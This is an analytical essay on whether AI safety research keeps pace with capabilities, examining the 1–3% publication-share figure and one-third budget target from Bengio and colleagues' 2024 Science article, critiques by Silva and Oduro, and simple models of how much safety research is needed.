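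*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, says that safety research is lagging and that humanity puts vast resources into making AI more powerful but far less into making it safe. Its 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning. In a University of Oxford press release, co-author Jan Brauner described safety and ethics as "an afterthought" in the AI world.

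Bengio and colleagues argue that a low share of safety research should worry people because developers can advance capabilities by training larger models with more computing power, but can't solve the main safety problems that way. They also expect few of these problems to disappear as models improve. Researchers have done comparatively little work on many of them, so more work may well bring progress.

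Their figures for capabilities show why comparing paper counts might overstate how well safety research is keeping pace. They report that each year investment in training the best models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times as efficient. Together, these rates imply about ten times as much effective computing power each year. The number of safety papers at the tracker's conferences took about a year to double. The two rates measure different things, and nobody knows how many safety papers would offset a tenfold increase in computing power, but paper counts leave out this growth.

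Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers suggests that more computing power may now produce some safety research, so the claim that computing power can't improve safety looks less certain than it did.

### Where the 1–3% figure comes from

The *Science* article cites two Georgetown sources for its estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety: the cluster study, which put the share at less than 1%, and ETO's dashboard, which the authors consulted in February 2024. ETO's first release put the share at 2%.

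Neither source gives a range of 1–3%. The *Science* article probably combined the two results and rounded outwards, though it doesn't explain the calculation. Ashwin Acharya co-wrote both the article and the cluster study, so he knew the study's limits well. He and Toner had called the study an initial, exploratory look.

The range was reasonable when the authors wrote it, but it soon became outdated because shares pooled across years lag behind a growing field. The tracker's share for 2024, the year the article appeared, was already 4.2%.

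Bengio and colleagues also place the figure directly after their claim about resources, as if a share of publications showed how people divide money and effort. The figure alone can't show that. A capabilities paper might cost ten times as much as a safety paper because it needs larger training runs. A company that spent 10% of its budget on safety and the rest on capabilities would then produce slightly more safety papers than capabilities papers, and a count would not reveal its low spending on safety.

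### A third of research budgets

Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. An earlier version of the paper made the same demand, according to The Decoder.

The article describes a one-third share for safety as comparable to the funding for capabilities. The two are equal if capabilities also get a third and the rest goes to other work, such as research on applications. If capabilities get all the rest, they receive twice as much as safety. The article gives no calculation for choosing a third over a fifth or a half, so the figure is better read as a judgement that safety should have roughly equal standing.

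This target is a share of budgets, while the 1–3% is a share of papers. The target also covers more, including ethical use and work that helps governments manage AI. Comparing the two therefore does not show that safety research must grow at least elevenfold. In Silva and Oduro's count, safety and ethics papers together made up 12.4% of accepted papers in 2025, up from 5.1% in 2020. That is still well below a third, but much closer to it than 1–3%.

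### A field that has overtaken ethics

Silva and Oduro argue that safety is already too prominent. They say it has become the dominant way to assess AI through money and political influence, and has drawn attention away from harms that people suffer now. They also say that companies' safety frameworks determine which tests get built, and that those tests influence which research gets funded and published.

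Their count gives this some support, because safety overtook ethics in 2025. The lead across all ten conferences was only 69 papers, so a few changes in the sorting rules could reverse it. At the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, safety led by 1,255 papers to 836, a margin too large for small changes in the rules to reverse.

Ethics research grew too, and 66% of ethics papers appeared at those seven mainstream conferences. Safety research grew faster, but the count doesn't show that it took researchers or funding away from ethics.

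Silva and Oduro also object that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, and that this share hardly changed while the field grew. By their percentages, however, the number of such papers rose from about 17 in 2020–2022 to about 229 in 2023–2025. The share supports their criticism of the field's priorities, but it doesn't show how much the work they want has grown.

Silva and Oduro's argument is compatible with the one in *Science*, because safety research can be larger than ethics research and still be tiny beside the rest of AI research. They found so few papers on catastrophic risks that their data support the worry about undersupply. Someone who fears catastrophe could accept those data and conclude that the field needs much more money.

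The conference tracker presents a more optimistic view of the trend. Researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations have contributed most to it, which is good news for anyone who worried that safety would remain the concern of a small community.

### Doubts about counting at all

Even the tracker's creators consider the quality of research more important than the number of papers. When Semafor reported ETO's first figures, it said technology companies were building enormous supercomputers and would probably keep what they learned from them secret. Safety researchers who needed that much computing power would have to work for those companies. A university team might therefore publish many papers about models it can afford to run and still learn little about the most capable ones.

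Bengio and colleagues cite a publication share, but they also doubt that publishing more papers will bring matching progress. They write that some safety problems may need breakthroughs and that technical work might not solve them in time. If one breakthrough matters more than a thousand ordinary papers, a yearly total is a poor measure of how close researchers are to it.

Despite this scepticism, a count near zero is informative even if a count of 500 isn't, because papers on a problem are a sign that someone is working on it. The tracker found nine papers on control in eight years, which is a good reason to check whether anyone is doing the work elsewhere, for example inside companies, and to be concerned if nobody is.

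### When 5% is enough

These disagreements depend partly on how much safety research the world needs. Imagine a field that publishes 10,000 papers a year, of which 500 (5%) concern safety. Dangerous systems will arrive in five years, and researchers must solve the main safety problems before then. Whether 500 papers a year is enough depends on what else is true:

| Assumptions | Safety papers needed | Result at 500 papers a year |
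|---|---|---|
| 20 problems, 50 papers each, and solutions work on all later systems | 1,000 in total | Finished in two years |
| 20 problems, 50 papers each, but solutions work on only one yearly generation of systems | 1,000 every year | Half the problems remain unsolved in every generation |
| 20 problems, 500 papers each, and solutions work on all later systems | 10,000 in total | Finished in 20 years, 15 years too late |
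| One new problem for every 1,000 other papers, 50 papers each | 475 every year | Just enough |

The first two cases differ only in whether a solution lasts. Counting papers greatly undervalues a safety method that works on every language model, because all developers can use it. But work on image classifiers may help little with agents that use tools. Bengio and colleagues say that some kinds of robustness improve as models grow while others stay the same or get worse, so whether a solution lasts probably depends on the problem.

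The third case changes how much progress a paper represents, which could easily differ between safety and capabilities. A capabilities researcher can often check a new method on a benchmark within days, while a safety researcher may be studying a failure that no current system shows.

All four cases assume that safety researchers work on the problems that matter. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together make up 4.3% of the safety papers in the tracker. If only that fraction of the 500 papers dealt with the 20 problems, the first case would take about 47 years instead of two.

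Only in the last case does the need for safety research grow in proportion to other research. Suppose that each other paper creates work for $k$ safety papers. With $S$ safety papers and $N$ others, safety research keeps up when $S \ge kN$, so the smallest adequate share is:

$$\frac{S}{S+N} = \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If $k$ is 0.05, a share of 4.8% is enough. A target of one-third corresponds to a $k$ of 0.5, meaning that every two units of other research create work for one unit of safety research. Nobody has estimated $k$, and a single value probably doesn't exist. A thousand papers on weather forecasting may create almost no new safety problems, while one paper that gives agents a new ability may create several.

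### Share, rate or deadline

If the work needed is a fixed amount $W$, what matters is whether researchers finish it in time. Suppose that safety output starts at $S$ papers a year and grows at a rate $g$. The field meets a deadline $T$ years away if:

$$S\,\frac{(1+g)^T-1}{g} \ge W$$

In the third case, 10,000 papers take 20 years at a constant 500 a year. If output grows by 40% a year, they take about six and a half. Safety's share could remain at 5% throughout, if all other research also grew by 40%. The share would then give no hint that safety research had become much more likely to finish on time. (Faster capabilities research might also bring the deadline forward, which could cancel the benefit.)

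Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, called it "utterly reckless" to increase AI systems' capabilities before understanding how to make them safe, in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). He objects to the order in which developers do the work, and his objection would stand whatever share of papers were about safety, because safety research could be half of all AI research and still come too late.

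Other proposals in the *Science* article fit this view better than its budget target does. Bengio and colleagues want strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI systems reach certain capabilities, and to relax if progress slows. They also want developers to show, through a structured safety case, that a system keeps risks within acceptable limits. Under such rules, developers would have to hold back more capable systems until they could show that the risks were acceptable, and regulators would judge each system on its own evidence without having to decide how many safety papers are enough.

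These rules would still depend on safety research, because regulators need tests they can trust. Bengio and colleagues point out that current tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out. They say decisions based on these tests need large safety margins until the tests improve.
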